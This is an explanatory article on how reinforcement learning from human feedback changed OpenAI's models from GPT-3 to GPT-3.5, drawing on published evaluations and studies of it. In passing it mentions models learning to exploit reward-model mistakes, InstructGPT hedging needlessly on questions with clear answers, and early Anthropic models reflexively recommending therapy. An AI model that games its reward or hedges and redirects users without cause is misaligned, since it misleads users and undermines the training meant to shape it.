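# What reinforcement learning from human feedback improved in GPT-3 to GPT-4, and which errors it left

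## GPT-3 in 2020: what it could do and how it failed

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model (a program that produces text), in May 2020. Its successors include GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of the chatbot ChatGPT, and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In those three years, OpenAI's models went from erratic text predictors to assistants that could pass professional exams. Many accounts credit reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this change. In RLHF, a second model, called the reward model, learns from human comparisons to predict how much people would like an answer, as a single number. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. The GPT-3 of 2020 had no such training, so its errors are a natural baseline for judging what RLHF did.

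### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the text so far, GPT-3 computes a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a setting called temperature is 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

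The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a huge body of text while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). A confident wrong guess adds a lot to that average, and a confident right one adds almost nothing. The formula doesn't measure truth, so if people often write a certain falsehood, predicting it lowers the average. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that the largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

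A user gets an answer from a base model by writing a prompt, a piece of text whose likely continuation is the answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls a prompt zero-shot if it contains no worked examples, one-shot if it contains one and few-shot if it contains several. A zero-shot prompt for translation might consist of an instruction and an English word, while a few-shot prompt would also include other English words with their French translations. Brown and colleagues used prompts for every task they gave GPT-3, without changing its parameters. They reported strong results on translation and question answering, but poor few-shot results on some datasets.

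Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. It continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning, these texts are example answers that people wrote or selected. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are both part of post-training, which is all training after pretraining.

Without post-training, GPT-3's output could depend heavily on the last word of a prompt. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) tested "davinci", the name under which OpenAI offered the 175-billion-parameter base model. Removing the word "Answer" from the end of the zero-shot prompts sharply reduced the share of usable outputs on most of the datasets in that test. On the web, an instruction may be followed by another instruction or a comment on it, so a model that predicts text won't necessarily carry it out.

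### Two collections of failures

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020) published a widely shared set of GPT-3's mistakes. He used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which opens with five factual questions and their correct answers to establish the format. GPT-3 handled ordinary questions well, answering that a giraffe has two eyes, a frog has four legs, and Thomas Jefferson was president in 1801. So Lacker tried questions that nobody would normally write down. When he asked how many eyes the sun has, GPT-3 answered, "The sun has one eye." When he asked how to sporgle a morgle, it answered, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600, which Lacker thought was a good guess in a way.

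GPT-3 also failed at short procedures. It correctly gave 999 as the number before 1,000, but gave "nine thousand and ninety-nine" as the number before 10,000. Lacker described a box with two shoes in it, added a pencil, took out one shoe and asked what was left. GPT-3 answered that a shoe was left, omitting the pencil. It also wrote a correct one-line program for reversing a list, but when Lacker gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it returned them in a scrambled order.

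The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3's everyday reasoning for *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an essay in MIT Technology Review. They wrote the openings of short stories, and a colleague with access to GPT-3 had the model continue them. In one, you pour yourself cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In a third, a lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean bathing suit. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit, where a bailiff showed the way in. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned which words go together but nothing about the things those words describe.

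A handful of stories is weak evidence for that conclusion. Marcus and Davis published every run in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 tests and marks 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They explained that they had designed the tests to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones the game handled sensibly. The near-even split therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in ordinary use.

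The full list also shows how much the results depended on temperature. At temperature 0, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. Given the same story at a higher, more random temperature, it proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. GPT-3 failed the grape juice item at both settings.

### The reply: write a better prompt

Lacker had already warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and had linked to demonstrations by the writer Gwern Branwen, who got the model to express uncertainty and keep track of a sequence of operations. Branwen concluded from many such cases that a good answer proves the model has the ability, but a bad answer may only be the result of a bad prompt.

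The prompt was at fault in the case of the nonsense questions. It opens with five sensible questions that each get a straight answer, so the most likely continuation is another straight answer, even to a nonsense question. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added a short preamble saying that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and two examples of it doing so. Arram Sabeti, in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, then tried a longer version of this prompt on new questions at temperature 0. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones, with no change to its parameters.

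This is good evidence that the base model could tell most nonsense from sense, but much weaker evidence that anyone could rely on it to do so. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" in the prompt were nonsense. It answered properly after Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions, and the 29 correct cases include this repaired one. "Where do people learn to play piano?" also got "yo be real", because the prompt had a nonsense question about rocks learning the piano. GPT-3 could also sort a question correctly and still answer it wrongly, as when it accepted "Can I walk to mars?" as sensible and said yes.

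Davis suspected that the prompt really separated common questions from unusual ones. In June 2022, Davis (2022) gave the then-current GPT-3 a third possible response, "I don't know", and asked it meaningful but unusual questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably.

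Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that a different prompt might have worked. Their essay includes a reworded grape juice problem, which explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offers two options. GPT-3 picked the safe one, but this is weak evidence because random guessing would do so half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They are right that this matters to users, who usually do not know the answer and so cannot keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right. But the objection concerns GPT-3's reliability and does not show that the ability was missing, and the two problems need different remedies.

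### Three explanations of an error

A model may get something wrong because it lacks the ability. In that case no prompt will help much, and the model needs more or different pretraining, or further training on the skill itself. Lacker suspected this of arithmetic on long numbers, which as far as he knew no neural network of the time had learned from examples. Evidence that an ability is missing has to come from many prompts, and Ye and colleagues supply some. Worked examples greatly increased the share of davinci's outputs that followed instructions on part-of-speech labelling, but made no significant difference on tasks that call for inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that davinci failed at labelling largely because it did not produce the expected kind of answer, and that its failures at inference had some further cause. The evidence is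 not conclusive, because some untried prompt might have worked.

Alternatively, the model may have the ability and not use it. In an example from a 2020 forum thread, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a user set up a conversation with a fictional Stephen Hawking and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. Hawking said eight. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line as well, in which the user politely objects and gives the correct answer, three. This is only one transcript, and the sum is trivial, but the model that produced the wrong answer could also produce the right one. The remedy in such cases is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. A better prompt can do this for one question, and post-training can do it more generally by making the good behaviour the default, so that users no longer have to search for the right wording.

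Finally, training may have rewarded the wrong answer. With Sabeti's prompt, the only nonsense question GPT-3 failed to reject was about the volume of a square, for which it gave a formula. Sabeti guessed that people online make this mistake all the time. If so, pretraining favoured the error, because repeating a common mistake helps predict text that contains it. Human feedback can have the same effect. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance, the reward model will score it higher and RLHF will make it more frequent. More training of the same kind entrenches such an error. Fixing it requires changing what training rewards, for instance with better data, different instructions to the raters or an automatic check of the answer.

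An error can have more than one of these causes. GPT-3 could often recognise nonsense when prompted to, so the sporgle answer was largely a failure to use an ability it had. Pretraining may also have contributed, if question-and-answer pages on the web rarely include questions that the writer refuses to take seriously.

### Why comparing successive models does not isolate RLHF

If RLHF mostly elicits abilities a model already has, it should fix errors the model makes by not using those abilities, leave errors caused by abilities it lacks, and add some errors where raters reward the wrong thing. The obvious test is to ask the newer models the old questions. People began doing this early, but the results are hard to interpret.

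The economist Gary Smith, in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), reported that in March 2022 GPT-3 gave sensible answers to questions it had failed in January. OpenAI had by then described a team of about 40 contractors who labelled data for fine-tuning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, and Smith asked whether they had simply fixed the answers. Targeted fixes would explain the change, but so would fine-tuning that improved answers in general, or a lucky run at a temperature above 0. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

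In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and got four correct answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that rerunning old failures can detect improvement but not decline. They tested the newer model, text-davinci-002, on 80 of their examples. It went off on bizarre tangents much less often, but on strict marking the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, a difference of about four items. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of the original six left and three joined, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

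Text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF, so this result does not show that human feedback improved how the model answered but left its reasoning about the same. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning to a base model trained on billions of lines of code as well as ordinary text. They add that OpenAI's documentation does not specify how the training of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series differed. At least the code training and the fine-tuning had changed, and probably other things as well.

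By GPT-4, the changes also included chat data, new sources of pretraining text and, apparently, size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the company pretrained the model on next-token prediction and then applied RLHF. Citing competition and safety, it gives no model size, training compute, dataset construction or further detail of the training method. Its results on GSM-8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, show how the effects of other changes could be mistaken for those of RLHF. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% and GPT-4 scored 92.0%, but the GPT-4 score came from the base model, before any RLHF. OpenAI had also included part of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data, and had prompted GPT-4 to write out its intermediate reasoning, a step that the results do not list for GPT-3.5.

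A fair test of RLHF compares the same base model before and after that training, with the same questions, prompts and sampling settings. Only OpenAI could run most of these comparisons on its models, and it published few.

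## InstructGPT, 2022: how human feedback was applied to GPT-3 and what it changed

InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, is one of the few models for which the company published a before-and-after comparison. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) and compared it with GPT-3 models of the same sizes. They also tested models that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their results show roughly what each training stage contributed.

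The method came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips and chose the better one. The clips were one to two seconds long, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). A reward model fitted to these choices guided the training. People had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues extended it from this single task to almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask for.

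### Demonstrations, rankings and the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. About 46% of these asked for writing such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. The contractors wrote other prompts because customers had rarely sent the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

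The researchers built a separate dataset for each stage of training. About 13,000 prompts came with demonstrations, which are answers written by contractors. Another 33,000 came with contractors' rankings of several model answers. The last 31,000 had no human labels and were used only for reinforcement learning.

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 on the demonstrations, going through them 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not been trained on, but the researchers continued because raters liked its answers more with further training.

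The researchers then built a reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. They replaced its last layer, which produces a probability for every possible token, with one that produces a single number. They used this reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine answers yield 36. In each pair, the reward model should give the higher score to the answer that the contractor ranked higher. Training lowers this quantity:

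loss(θ) = −(1 / number of pairs) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here θ denotes the reward model's parameters, x the prompt, y_w the answer that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. The reward model gives answer y the score r_θ(x, y), and E is the average over the comparison data. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the difference between two scores into a probability.

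If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers the first answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer scores 1 point higher, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. *B-Pref* (2021) identifies this way of turning scores into preferences as the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues had also used.

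This formula, like the pretraining one, does not measure truth, so a lot depends on what the contractors look for. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The three criteria resemble the "helpful, honest, and harmless" standard in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

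### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage, the model receives a customer's prompt and writes a complete answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. PPO makes this change in small steps, by limiting how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities. The full objective, which training tries to raise, is:

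objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

φ denotes the parameters of the model being trained. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model it started from gives the same answer. The first average is over customers' prompts and the answers generated by the model being trained.

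The term with β penalizes the trained model for moving away from the starting model. If the trained model gives its answers much higher probabilities than the starting model did, the logarithm is large and the objective falls. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is used because a reward model makes mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them if it moves too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. Human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with a β of 2.

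The γ term mixes in some pretraining. It averages log π_RL(x) over passages x from GPT-3's original training data, and this average is higher when the model still predicts those passages well. Ouyang and colleagues call the version without this term PPO and the version with it PPO-ptx. The name InstructGPT normally refers to PPO-ptx, for which they set γ to 27.8.

### Why this mostly reweights answers the model already gives

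The objective has an exact solution if γ is 0. Take a single prompt, and suppose that the new probabilities π(y) could take any values. The task is to choose them so as to maximise the sum over all answers of π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) ]. Now define:

π_opt(y) = π_SFT(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_SFT(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the sum cancels π_SFT and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π_opt.

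So in the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score. An answer that had zero probability stays at zero. The odds of one answer over another are multiplied by exp(score gap / β).

Suppose β is 1 and every answer to a question is either right or wrong. If the right answer scores 2 points higher, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that was right 10% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with odds of 7.4 to 9, which is about 45%. But a model that was right 0.01% of the time ends at 0.07%, a change users would hardly notice. If raters instead prefer the wrong answer by 2 points, the model that was right 10% of the time ends at about 1.5%.

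A β of 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but it is 50 times the value that Ouyang and colleagues used. With their β of 0.02, a gap of 2 would multiply the odds by e^100, making even the 0.01% answer nearly certain. In practice, rare answers stay rare because PPO learns only from answers the model writes, not because of the penalty. The models wrote about 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. An answer with a 10% probability has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight tries, but an answer with a 0.01% probability has only a 0.08% chance.

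This is only a tendency, because all prompts share the same parameters, so what a model learns from one prompt can change its answers to others. For example, InstructGPT learned to follow some instructions in French, although more than 96% of its feedback data was in English.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the blog post that announced the InstructGPT models, suggests that their training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The argument is based on how little computation this training used compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) RLHF is therefore unlikely to have taught the model much new knowledge, but a short training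 run could still teach a narrow skill.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI company, looked for a way to measure the difference between selecting existing behaviours and learning new skills. They trained models of seven sizes with up to 52 billion parameters. For much of training, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They would expect this pattern if the model was making only small changes to its original behaviour. It also resembles the result of drawing many answers from the original model and keeping the best. They conjectured that RLHF might be selecting among existing behaviours during this stretch of training, and that new skills might show up as a departure from the pattern. They called the question itself "subtle,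 perhaps ill-defined".

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. In a typical example from OpenAI, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3 continues with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang, while InstructGPT explains the moon landing.

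A better prompt can fix much of this, so Ouyang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt. Two of them spent an hour each looking for good prompts, and they used the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The prompt closed part of the gap, which fits the idea that GPT-3 had abilities it did not show by default, but an hour's effort from each person was not enough to close all of it.

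Supervised fine-tuning explains another part of the improvement. Raters ranked the SFT model above GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73% of the time in a direct comparison. The second result is the paper's closest measure of what reinforcement learning added, but it is imperfect because InstructGPT started from a slightly different SFT model than the one raters saw. That model had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some pretraining data mixed in.

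The best-known result is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Raters were comparing how useful the answers were, so a more capable model could still lose if its answers ignored the request. The large GPT-3 scored 78% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, while the small InstructGPT scored 55%.

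Fine-tuning GPT-3 on public instruction data worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. One likely reason is that the public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

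The contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers had also produced the rankings used to train it, so their verdict might have reflected only their own taste. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. In another test, the researchers split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72% of preferences from contractors whose data they had been trained on, and 70% from those in the group left out. For comparison, two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

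The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results, although the largest PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

These tests make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the second group of raters came from the same two companies as the first, and no one in either group had written the prompts or had to rely on the answers. Errors that one group found hard to spot were probably hard for the other to spot too. The raters' preferences are good evidence that an answer addresses the request, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

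### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness partly on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. On these tasks, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the hallucination rate, and reinforcement learning then raised it part of the way back. In OpenAI's blog post, which combines results for all three model sizes, the rate was 41% for GPT-3, 8% for the SFT models and 17% for InstructGPT. The post doesn't explain why the InstructGPT figure is lower than the 21% in the paper. The SFT models may have hallucinated less because they wrote shorter answers, which leave less room for invented information. The contractors' demonstrations used to train them were short.

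The second measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to OpenAI, the best model in the first tests was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions from the web. A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by always answering "I have no comment", so the benchmark also counts answers that are both truthful and informative.

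The InstructGPT paper states in its introduction that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". Both descriptions have some basis because they rest on different ways of scoring the answers.

The claim that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 matches the automatic scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark, which come from a version of GPT-3 that predicts how a person would rate each answer. The blog post combines the results for all model sizes and reports 22% for GPT-3 and 41% for InstructGPT. For the largest models, the gain varied a lot with the prompt. The score rose from 25% to 69% with a plain question-and-answer prompt, from 23% to 49% with an instruction to be careful, and from 24% to only 32% with both.

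Human ratings on TruthfulQA showed a "small but significant" gain in truthfulness from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Human ratings were used instead of the automatic scorer after Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, found that the scorer was too generous to InstructGPT and warned about it. In the scorer's training data, answers with caveats were more often true, and InstructGPT used caveats constantly. Its answers were also long and usually mentioned something specific, so they looked informative even when they asserted very little. The human ratings therefore deserve more weight than the automatic scores.

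Human feedback changed InstructGPT's toxicity mainly by making the model follow instructions more closely. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when prompted for biased and offensive language, it was much more toxic.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability, which corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit. On one set of 1,508 pairs, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both averaged 0.41 bits. An instruction to be respectful and unbiased lowered InstructGPT's average to 0.24 bits, which counts as more bias. The researchers noted that the model seemed to become more certain of its choices,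 whether or not they matched a stereotype.

### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other things, a loss called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found one on several public tests. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a paragraph, some of which can't be answered from it. DROP also has questions about a passage, but answering them takes simple reasoning, such as finding which age group had the second most people. The other two tests are HellaSwag and translation from French into English. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, and higher is better on every test.

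| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
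| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO without pretraining updates did worse than GPT-3 on every row. Mixing in pretraining updates (PPO-ptx) reversed much of the decline. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, matched it on few-shot SQuADv2 and recovered about two thirds or more of the loss in translation. The zero-shot DROP score barely recovered, and most of that loss had already happened during supervised fine-tuning.

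Some of the tax may come from style. F1 and BLEU measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference, so a correct answer in a long sentence scores lower than the same answer in two words. Style cannot explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the model only has to give the right option the highest probability. That drop was about 3 or 4 points, much smaller than the drops in translation and on SQuADv2.

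Although some other scores fell, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on a test that asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage. Without examples, GPT-3 got 56% of these yes-or-no questions right, which is little better than guessing, while the SFT model got 57% and InstructGPT got 67%. With worked examples, GPT-3 got 61% and InstructGPT got 77%. The test has only 277 questions, but this is some evidence that human feedback can help with simple inference, even though nobody had designed the training for that.

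Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining updates. When the researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply.

Bai and colleagues were more optimistic about the alignment tax. They averaged the results of seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF made their small models worse, but it improved their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on zero-shot tests and left them about the same on few-shot tests. They called this an "alignment bonus". They also warned that they had collected their feedback on the answers of 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

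Model size alone cannot explain the difference between the two companies' results. In OpenAI's experiments, plain PPO lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 7 points for the smallest model, 11 for the middle one and 21 for the largest. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, the loss was 3 to 4 points at every size. The teams trained their models differently, and Anthropic's tests did not include translation or SQuADv2, where OpenAI saw some of its largest losses. Later work also suggests that training details matter. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) still found an alignment tax in models trained with PPO, and the size of that tax depended on how the researchers designed the reward.

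The bonus seems to come more from drawing out ability the model already had than from adding new ability. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the programming scores of a 52-billion-parameter model, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. But the same model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF version when they put a couple of code examples in its prompt.

### Simple mistakes that remained

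Ouyang and colleagues listed several simple mistakes that the largest InstructGPT model still made. They chose the prompts to illustrate particular problems but did not select among the model's answers.

One prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote that socks have the flavour of enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer, then listed theories it attributed to unnamed experts, such as that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state. InstructGPT's tone was much more sensible, but it accepted the false premise just as GPT-3 had. The researchers suspected that the model had not learned to deal with false premises because few training prompts contained them. That is plausible, since GPT-3 could already recognise most nonsense questions when given the right prompt.

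Another prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors it might depend on, and ended with possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. These included the right answer, but InstructGPT didn't identify it as such.

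The researchers suspected that the feedback itself had caused the hedging. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know. If contractors then favoured hedged answers in general, the reward model would have learned to score hedging highly, even on questions with a clear answer. Evans and colleagues saw the same pattern on TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT often answered that it was difficult to say definitively because the answer depended on various factors. They pointed out that this statement is false if those factors are not what makes the question hard. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem at Anthropic, where many of their early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team believed it had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

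OpenAI's instructions to the raters who graded the finished models in the final evaluation warned about both mistakes. They gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer should reject the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could greatly reduce both mistakes by collecting prompts that provoke them and adding these to the training data.

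OpenAI's researchers also noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a prompt set several conditions at once, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with some single conditions, such as writing a summary with a given number of sentences. The researchers didn't explain why several conditions were harder. A lack of examples seems unlikely to be the cause, because about 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained explicit constraints, and InstructGPT did follow constraints more often than GPT-3. Part of the problem may be that each added condition is another chance to fail. A model that meets each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others, will meet three of them together only 51% of the time. Raters may also have missed some of these failures, since checking where ten old films are set takes far more work than counting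 them.

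## The GPT-3.5 models, 2022 to early 2023: separating human feedback from other changes

OpenAI did not publish a comparison like InstructGPT's for its next models, the GPT-3.5 series. But it sold access to several of them at the same time, so outsiders could give the same questions to models from different stages of training. Until late 2022, they had to guess which stage each model came from. The name GPT-3.5 became public only when OpenAI published its "Model index for researchers" page. Before that, most users thought text-davinci-002 was another version of GPT-3.

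### Six models and two ways of using ratings

The table shows how the models descend from one another, mostly as Ye and colleagues reconstructed it from OpenAI's documentation.

| Model | Built on | Training that OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | nothing earlier | pretraining (the original GPT-3) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3 | training on text and billions of lines of code |
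| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 or text-davinci-002 (accounts differ) | RLHF with PPO |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | tuning for chat |

Some writers shorten text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", but OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a later base model with no instruction training.

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on model answers that raters scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It uses human ratings only to choose which answers to imitate. Some researchers use "RLHF" loosely to include this, because repeatedly generating answers, rating them and training on the best also steers a model towards high ratings. In the stricter sense, RLHF means training against a reward model, and OpenAI's index lists that method separately from FeedME.

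The two methods push a model in similar directions. Suppose the models that write the candidate answers give answer y the probability q(y), and raters give that answer full marks with probability s(y). A model that perfectly imitated the surviving answers would have these probabilities:

π(y) = q(y) × s(y) / Z

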